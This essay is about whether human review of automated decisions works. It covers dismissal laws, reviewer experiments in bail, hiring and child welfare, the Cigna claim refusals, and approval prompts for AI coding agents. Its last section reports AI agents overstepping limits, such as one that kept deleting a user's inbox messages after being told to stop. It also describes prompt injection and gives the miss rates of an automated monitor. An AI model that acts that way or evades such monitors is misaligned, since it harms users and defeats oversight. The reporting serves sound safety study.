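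Italy has gone further with Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179, in force since 23 October 2026, which applies when an employer uses an AI system. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), final decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline and performance assessment can't rest solely on automated processing and must be subject to "effective and independent human decision-making". Employees can't waive this requirement, even by consenting. A decision that breaches it is void, so a worker whose dismissal breached it would not legally have been dismissed.

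The Italian rule doesn't cover recruitment or candidate selection, even when a candidate is eliminated as a result. The recruiter in the ICO's example, who doesn't read the applications of candidates marked red, wouldn't breach Article 41 if she worked in Italy, but she could still breach the GDPR, which also applies there. The exclusion is odd because rejection at the sorting stage is easy to automate. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

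### Evidence that backs up the output

A reviewer may consider a score carefully but have no other information to judge it by. California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, addresses this problem in dismissals and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer "primarily relies" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the result.

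The supporting evidence can be a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it to dismiss anyone. The reviewer therefore has a definite task, and someone else can check the result. The manager would have to identify evidence about each driver that supports the dismissal.

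The drafting has a weakness, though, because the wording quoted by the National Law Review lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty scanner missed a third of one driver's deliveries. The program would calculate that she is slow, and a manager who checked the same delivery log would confirm only that the program had read it correctly. A call to her supervisor might reveal the fault, but the employer could choose to check the log instead.

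The Act also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and the National Law Review expects lawsuits over the phrase. An employer could say that the score was only one of several factors. But once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied fully with the review and notice requirements.

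An employer that primarily relied on a system to dismiss a worker must also tell the worker in writing that it did so, and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. Public prosecutors can also sue and seek punitive damages. A union agreement can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly and includes certain other protections.

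### A second look on request

Some legislators let the automated decision stand unless the person affected objects. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. British law has a similar safeguard. In California, a business can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the right to opt out.

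Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted in May 2026, has the most detailed rules on human involvement. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions, so a company can't avoid it merely by having someone approve the output. A person who gets a bad outcome can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the reviewer needs authority to change the decision, training, and enough information to understand the output and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the program's output.

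On paper, that review is better than any the manager gave. Rules the state proposed in August 2026 would make it stricter. Where feasible, the reviewer couldn't be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The employer would have to protect the reviewer from pressure and retaliation, and the reviewer couldn't use automated decision technology for the review. The answer would be due within 45 days, with reasons specific to the evidence.

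Employers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 200 drivers asked and each review took two hours, the reviews would take 400 hours, and one full-time reviewer has roughly 250 working hours in 45 days. Under the proposed rules, the employer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable, and cost would be one factor alongside the harm to the worker and whether that harm is reversible. The rules would presume that review is reasonable when the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. A dismissal might not meet that description, because the company can always take the driver back.

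Another proposed rule would require the employer, where possible, to suspend the bad outcome until the review is finished. This could matter more to the driver than the reviewer's qualifications. If the driver asks for a review promptly, a review after the decision would work much like authorisation before it.

It is unclear when Colorado will enforce these requirements. The federal government has joined a lawsuit against the state's original AI law, and Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes an April 2026 court order that also covers the Act that replaced it. The order bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned request to block the Act. That request isn't due until the state has adopted its final rules. The Act remains valid in the meantime, but a company that ignored it in early January 2027 might never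 face enforcement for that violation.

### A system that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act places much of the responsibility for human oversight on the system's developer. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those intended for decisions about dismissal. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system if necessary. The employer must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

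The developer must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Legislators rarely write a psychological tendency into a statute, and this requirement is fairly modest. A person can know all about automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. Kaczmarczyk criticises the Act, much as she does the GDPR, for listing forms of oversight without criteria for judging whether the oversight works.

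For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent (20 per cent of 20 per cent). In practice they look at the same blurred image and may well make the same mistake, so the true figure is probably between 4 and 20 per cent.

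The second person also makes it easier to block a correct match, because both have to confirm it. If each wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the true matches, the pair rejects

$$1-(1-b)^2,$$

which is nearly $2b$ when $b$ is small. Legislators seem to have accepted that cost because a false match can put an innocent person in a cell. Yet they also allowed an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Police are the users most likely to arrest someone over a false match, so the exemption could remove the check where it is most useful.

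The main high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation.

### Two hundred dismissals in an afternoon

The manager breaks hardly any of these rules. The duties fall mainly on the company, as the employer and the user of the data, and on the developer of the program. If the company blames him for approving too fast, he becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though a judge could still hold the company responsible.

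None of these rules sets a minimum time for a decision, so 72 seconds is evidence but not in itself a breach. He might have read the files the week before, and some cases might be simple, such as a driver who hasn't turned up for three months. But suppose the company's records show that he did no earlier work on the cases and opened only nine of the 200 files that afternoon. The table assumes that each rule is already in force and covers the company.

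| Rule | Does the company break it? | What somebody would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, for the 191 unopened files, unless an exception applies | That nobody with enough knowledge really assessed the driver's case |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Only if it fails to provide the safeguards for automated decisions | That he applied the score without considering it, and that drivers had no notice or no way to contest it |
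| Italy, Decree 179 | Very likely, and those dismissals would be void | That the employer used an AI system and nobody made an independent decision about the driver |
| California privacy regulations | Only if it fails to provide notice, explanations and an opt-out or a valid alternative | That the manager failed any one of the three conditions for a reviewer |
| California SB 947 | Yes, for each dismissal that relied mainly on the score without corroboration | That the employer used an automated system, after which it must prove its defence |
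| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not by the approvals alone | That it later withheld the required notice, or refused a reasonable request for review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not by the approvals alone | That the developer's design kept people from understanding or overriding the output |

If he properly read the nine files he opened, those drivers may have had a human decision while their 191 colleagues did not. The ICO's view is that human involvement has to exist for each person, so the company can't use these nine cases to defend the rest. Under SB 947, showing that he opened a file would not be enough either, because something in it has to support the dismissal.

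The AI Act helps a dismissed driver least. A developer could supply a clear screen, a working override button and a warning about automation bias, and the manager could still approve everything without reading it. The driver could try to show that the company assigned oversight to a manager without proper training, but that is a different complaint from saying that the manager never looked at her case.

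A driver who receives one letter has no way of knowing that the manager approved 199 others that afternoon. The company has the timestamps and the record of which files he opened, so the burden of proof matters. The Uber drivers won largely because Uber couldn't show what its reviewers knew, and SB 947 puts the employer in a similar position by statute. The notice it requires would also help, because the company would have to tell each driver in writing that a person had corroborated the output. The company's own records would show that this was untrue for 191 of them.

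## Whether reviewers correct decisions about people

If the manager at the delivery company had opened all 200 files, most of the laws would treat the dismissals as human decisions. But the drivers would be better off only if he could tell which of the program's proposals were wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, usually by paying members of the public to judge defendants, borrowers or patients with a program's help, though a few have studied professionals. The results are mostly discouraging, with an important exception from a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

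### Better than people alone, worse than the score

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. To test how people use such scores, Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), trained a model on the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what each one had gone on to do. They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk for each, in steps of 10 per cent. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the model's estimate.

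Participants earned more for better estimates. If $p$ is the estimate and $y$ is 1 for a defendant who missed court or was arrested and 0 for one who did neither, the reward was

$$1-(p-y)^2.$$

| | Average reward | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positives are defendants who neither missed court nor were arrested, but whose estimated risk crossed a 50 per cent threshold. People who saw the score were more accurate than people who didn't, but less accurate than the score alone. None of the averages is impressive, because roughly 30 per cent of the released defendants missed court or were arrested, and somebody who answered "30 per cent" every time would have averaged about 0.79 if the sample resembled the whole group.

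Participants also couldn't judge their own performance or the model's. Those who felt more confident tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they saw. This counts against the premise that a person can tell when the program is wrong.

This finding may not generalise far, because the participants weren't judges and half of them finished within 12 minutes. They also had almost no information that the model hadn't already used, apart from the defendant's race and sex. And judges do more than predict. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many such decisions balance risk against competing goals. They worry that a score could lead officials to focus on risk at the expense of other values, so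 that a better prediction might not lead to a better decision.

Still, the pattern in the table is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than a hundred experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, as Wilson and colleagues report, people working with a program did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. A pair can fail this demanding standard and still beat the person working alone, as Green and Chen's participants did. But Vaccaro and her co-authors also found that combining the two lowered performance where the program was better than the person, and raised it where the program wasn't. This supports Green's doubts about asking staff to correct a program that predicts better than they do.

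### Unfair recommendations

Lawmakers expect reviewers to catch discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. To test this, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with a program's recommendations. The program was either designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one.

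A reviewer who overrides good and bad proposals at the same rate adds more errors than she removes, unless more than half the proposals are wrong. The main result of the European experiment shows no sign that the professionals trusted the discriminatory program less, but the experiment doesn't prove that they overrode good and bad recommendations at the same rate. Even a discriminatory program makes many unobjectionable recommendations, and similar overall override rates could conceal some well-chosen overrides.

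The Commission's two public accounts of the project differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice" and followed their own preferences, such as regarding some nationalities as more reliable. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that the fair program reduced gender bias but didn't remove the influence of the reviewers' existing biases. So the advice had some effect, and choosing a fairer program seems to have protected applicants more than the reviewers did.

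Reviewers can also make a program's results less fair. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen measured how far participants moved from the estimate they would have made without the program's score. When the score was higher than that estimate, participants moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. They also went above the score in 30 per cent of their estimates for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants.

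The model didn't use race, but participants could see it. Race had some direct influence on how far they followed a high score, but part of the racial gap came from double counting. Suppose a score is 40 per cent partly because the defendant has three previous convictions. A participant notices the convictions, feels they must matter, and raises the estimate to 50 per cent. Black defendants in the data had more previous convictions on average, so double counting raised their estimates more often.

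There is also evidence that people don't simply defer to computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice attributed to an algorithm than the same advice attributed to a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, regardless of the advice's source. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants, who showed no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people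 forget the scandal.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate how likely an inmate is to reoffend. An official then confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures are less damning than they look, because officials also confirm low ratings, which may usually be right. But officials don't see how often the system's high-risk ratings turn out to be wrong.

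Agudo and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that an official who sees the rating first never has to form an independent view. They recruited 150 people in Spain and gave each person three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave its own verdict. The other group gave its verdict before seeing the rating.

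When the system was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the rating. When the system was right, 63 per cent of those who saw its ratings first got both cases right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged first. Seeing the rating first moved people's verdicts towards it whether it was right or wrong, so whether an independent first verdict is more accurate depends on how often the system is wrong.

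The people who had judged first then saw the system's wrong rating and decided whether to confirm or change it. Only 32 of the 74 (43 per cent) gave the right answer, although 49 had done so before seeing the rating. This was not significantly better than the other group's 34 per cent at the same step.

Only 10 of the 74 people adopted the wrong rating and 32 gave the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The bad advice mostly made people unsure. A manager deciding on a dismissal has no medium option, and the experiment doesn't show which way these people would have gone if forced to choose. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. Agudo and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that wrong advice reduces accuracy, particularly when people see it before they judge.

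If reviewers reach better verdicts before they see the program's result than after, an organisation should record both verdicts. It could send a case to a second person whenever the first verdict differs from the program's result, so the reviewer wouldn't have to settle the disagreement alone. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions goes further by not showing its reviewers the fraud score at all.

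Judging first also came out best in a larger comparison. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed borrowers. Each participant judged 40 cases. To compare the arrangements, they calculated the gain

$$G=\frac{S_{\text{arrangement}}-S_{\text{people alone}}}{S_{\text{score alone}}-S_{\text{people alone}}},$$

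where each $S$ is an average accuracy score, calculated in the same way as the rewards in their earlier experiment. A gain of 0 means that people did no better than they would have without the score, and a gain of 1 means that they did as well as the score alone.

| What participants did | Gain, defendants | Gain, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the score with the case | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Made an estimate, saw the score, then estimated again | 0.60 | 0.82 |
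| Saw the score, then learned the true outcome after each estimate | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Having people judge before they saw the score also reduced the racial gap in how far a high score raised their estimates, from 0.38 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means adopting the score completely. Accuracy improved only modestly, by about as much as Green and Chen would have expected from making the score itself 1 per cent better. No arrangement was as accurate as the score alone.

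### Explanations, feedback and warnings

One of Green and Chen's arrangements explained each score by listing the facts that had pushed it up or down. Participants who saw these explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the score. With borrowers, they relied on the score more when it was more accurate, as a reviewer should, but with defendants they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

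Other researchers have had similarly mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites some studies in which explanations helped and others in which they made people rely on the program even more. It also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors, which found that explanations had no significant effect on performance.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard Business School field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened new ventures. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to go along with the AI. The evaluators were judging ventures, not job applicants or benefit claims, but quickly sifting a pile of applications is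 similar work. A plausible rationale probably gives a busy reviewer a reason to agree, while checking whether it is true takes time.

An explanation may be much more useful to the person the decision is about than to the manager reviewing it. If the delivery company tells a driver that the program scored her low because of missed deliveries, she can reply that her scanner was broken. The manager could not learn that from the explanation alone.

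Feedback did more harm than explanations did. When Green and Chen told participants what had happened after each case, those who assessed defendants did no better than people who had never seen a score. This seems to be because a defendant either comes to court or doesn't, and many participants responded by estimating 0 or 100 per cent. A single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 30 per cent was sensible. Training on real cases might work better if reviewers saw results for large groups of similar people, but Green and Chen didn't test that.

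The evidence for plain warnings is better. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from patients with an invented disease. In the first, they told some participants that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The statements are equivalent, but participants told about the errors were less likely to follow wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases also helped.

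This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that developers help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But in the third experiment, people who worked without the AI made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning, so for that task it would have been better not to use that flawed program.

### What the Allegheny screeners had

Green cites Allegheny County's child welfare tool in favour of human judgment. The county runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a score that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault caused the system to calculate some of the scores from wrong inputs. The screeners didn't know about the fault, so it created an unplanned test of whether they would follow bad scores.

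De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong than when it was right, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the screeners had information that the score didn't include, because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records. They were experienced staff who did this work every day, and they had the authority to disagree with the score, at least with a supervisor's support. Suppose the fault left a family's earlier reports out of the calculation and produced a low score. A screener who had just heard a teacher describe bruises, and who could see three earlier reports in the file, could tell that the score looked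 wrong without understanding the model.

The screeners had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Information seems the most likely, since the recruitment and banking professionals also came from the relevant field and still followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one. The study by De-Arteaga and her co-authors lacked random assignment, but it deserves more weight than that might suggest because it is one of the few to use real decisions.

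But this kind of fault may be unusually easy to notice, because the scores it produced didn't fit the records in front of the screener. If a model has learned to overstate the risk for poor families because they appear in more public records, those records will seem to support the score. The Allegheny result is therefore a good reason to expect reviewers to catch malfunctions, but a weaker one to expect them to catch bias.

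### 1.2 seconds per refusal

Even a well-informed reviewer needs time to use the information. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for the news organisation ProPublica, describes how the American health insurer Cigna handled certain claims. A program called PXDX compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each test or procedure. When the diagnosis didn't match, the program passed the claim to a company doctor, who could refuse a batch of claims together without opening the patients' files.

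According to company records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If they had spent four minutes on each claim, like the nurse with the target of 15 cases an hour, they would have needed 20,000 hours.

Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for one of the patients, who appealed until the refusal was overturned. He was a doctor, so he was better equipped than most patients to argue with an insurer.

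Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple way of matching codes, not artificial intelligence, and that it used PXDX to pay routine claims faster. It also said that the process didn't deny anyone care, because doctors reviewed these claims after patients had been treated.

The first part of this reply doesn't help much, since Robodebt also ran on a simple written rule. The second part is right about the treatment, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna could have made a better defence, which is that if the list is medically sound, a doctor has nothing to add to most of these refusals, and 1.2 seconds is as good as 20 minutes. The reporters didn't establish what share of the refusals was wrong, so this can't be ruled out. But it would mean that the doctor's approval was a formality. And somebody would still have to open the file to catch the claims that a list handles badly, such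 as one where the patient's symptoms appear in the notes but not in the diagnosis code.

The case for lower caseloads is based largely on arithmetic and examples like this one. None of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. More time would probably have helped Cigna's doctors, who had medical records they didn't open, but it might not have helped Green and Chen's participants, who had nothing further to read.

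Giving each reviewer fewer cases may also work better if someone chooses the cases well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of answers the system tended to mark badly. The researchers asked participants about their experience but didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. Concentrating on known weaknesses also doesn't address undiscovered ones.

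### The reviewer after a year

Most of these experiments lasted one session, whereas a real reviewer may see the same program's output every day for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) covers 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the program.

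They propose measuring several effects separately. Let $Y$ be the average quality of outcomes at a given time for people who have never had the program ($Y_{\text{never}}$), who are using it for the first time ($Y_{\text{first}}$), who have had it throughout ($Y_{\text{always}}$), or who have just lost it after using it until then ($Y_{\text{removed}}$). Then:

- The immediate effect is $Y_{\text{first}}-Y_{\text{never}}$.
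- The habituation effect is $Y_{\text{always}}-Y_{\text{first}}$.
- The global effect is $Y_{\text{always}}-Y_{\text{never}}$, which equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is $Y_{\text{removed}}-Y_{\text{never}}$.

Suppose reviewers get 80 decisions in 100 right without a program and 88 on the first day they use one. After a year they have stopped checking it, and they get 78 right. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 and the habituation effect is a loss of 10, so the agency ends up 2 worse off. A trial that ended on the first day would have measured only the gain. If the agency withdraws the program after that year and the reviewers get only 74 right, they have also lost some of their own skill.

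In many trials, a doctor sees a program's advice for some patients, chosen at random, but not for others. Wang and Baiocchi argue that this design can mislead, because seeing the advice for some patients can affect the doctor's decisions about the rest. In their simulations, such trials gave biased results when doctors grew too trusting, got tired of alerts, or gradually learned when to trust the program. They didn't measure which of these happens to real reviewers.

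Other evidence suggests that using a program can make people's own judgement better or worse. In Vicente and Matute's line of research, people who had used a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after they stopped using it. In Green and Chen's research, by contrast, participants who estimated each defendant's risk before seeing the score became better at those first estimates than people who never saw scores. People seem to have learned from the program in both cases, so the effect on their judgement depends on how good the program's output is.

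Judges have sometimes become less deferential to algorithms over time. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores when deciding on release before trial. The scoring tool recommended releasing 90 per cent of defendants immediately without bail money. According to a study that Green and Chen summarise, the actual share rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges often didn't follow the tool's recommendations, but it isn't clear from these figures whether they were correcting its mistakes or ignoring good advice.

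To find out what happens in a particular office, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving reviewers the program at different times and later taking it away from some of them, also at different times. Other reviewers would have it throughout or never. An agency that was introducing a program gradually could do much of this anyway, though some staff would have to go without the program until the trial ended. The agency would also need more reviewers to get a precise answer than if it simply compared those with the program and those without.

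## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Unlike people who review benefit claims or dismissals, who decide other people's cases, users of a software agent authorise steps that a program proposes on their own behalf. The agent works through a task by itself, with a language model choosing each step. When a developer asks a coding agent for a new feature, for example, it reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result. The user may have to authorise a great many steps. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that approval prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day.

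### From a proposed action to a prompt

A language model only produces text, so it can't delete a file or send an email directly. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that one session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

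Before carrying out an action the model requests, the harness checks the request against its rules. These allow some actions automatically, such as reading a file in the project, and may block others. For the rest, the harness shows the user the proposed command and waits for an answer. Typically the user can allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the model can propose something else.

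The pause for approval is only reliable if the harness enforces it. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She had only instructed the model, and nothing outside it blocked the deletions.

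A refusal may also achieve less than the user expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to the method, for instance because it involved opening a sensitive file. But if the user objected to the goal, the second attempt can feel like overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave.

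The prompt often gives the user too little information to judge an action, because it shows the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. In another of their examples, a developer approves a command to build a project, and a malicious component hidden in the project reads the developer's private login key. The developer has the power to stop the command but can't see what it will do, and so lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

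Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They list uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 reports, and in 80 they list the user's decision to let the agent run without asking. People write such reports when something goes wrong or they find a weakness, so the counts can't measure how often a prompt prevents harm.

### Approval as a habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the prompts for single actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, gave the figure as 93 per cent. Like a low override rate, neither figure is strong evidence by itself, since most of the actions may have been safe.

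More tellingly, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people evidently do object when they can assess what they are shown. But a developer can read a plan, unlike a command, without working out what a line of code does, and she may reject it because she prefers another design rather than because she sees any danger.

Anthropic attributes the near-automatic approval of commands to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The product asks for approval by default, but many users have set it to ask less often. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. About 62 per cent had at some point switched off the prompts altogether or clicked "don't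 ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns companies against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust in their agent, since people may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving.

Developers' own accounts support the warning. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. This leaves a gap in their checking, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

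Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledge seems unlikely to make people careless, so the two groups probably differ in some other way. But the result gives little support to the idea that warning reviewers will make them careful.

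Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without examining them properly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### The planted command

In 2026 Anthropic tested reviewers with a planted error instead of relying on approval rates. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

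Only 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the theory of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved the dangerous command. Roughly 83 per cent of those who saw it early on also approved it, before they had much time to get tired. Shorter sessions or more breaks would at best bring reviewers back to that early rate, at which about 17 per cent didn't approve the command.

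Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result to justify changing it. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake might well check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated are also often more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the exact figure of 13.6 per cent may not carry over to real work.

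Yan's experiment, which had no backing from an employer or institution, gave a much higher figure. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions, seven of which were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach.

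This task was easier than the one Anthropic set. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third described overreach, so anyone who paid attention soon found something to refuse.

Yan's figure is also harder to interpret. Thirty of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because the user hadn't requested it. Some of them may have thought the call was a good idea, in which case it's doubtful that approving it was a mistake. That reasoning is weaker for the 12 who let the assistant read private messages, and it doesn't justify approving a clearly dangerous command.

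For another 44 of Yan's participants, a model screened the actions first. It let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. These participants saw fewer prompts, and most of those prompts deserved a refusal, but they blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreach. Selecting prompts better therefore isn't enough to make people refuse.

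### A program that reviews the agent

Alternatively, the screening program can refuse actions by itself. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second program reviews each proposed action in place of a person and allows, blocks or escalates it.

In the system Anthropic describes, reading files and making edits inside the project go ahead without review, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to check later. Another language model reviews actions that could do more harm, using only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them to redirect the agent (prompt injection).

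The automated reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower one reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested the arrangement on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

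The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. Anthropic has a reason to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of such guardrails, warns that users who keep running into wrongful refusals may disable the guardrail, leaving them with no protection.

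When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The automated reviewer did far better than the testers on the commands planted in the 2026 experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved, and did equally well in long sessions. A person would have added little as a second check, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, and the other 110 got past both.

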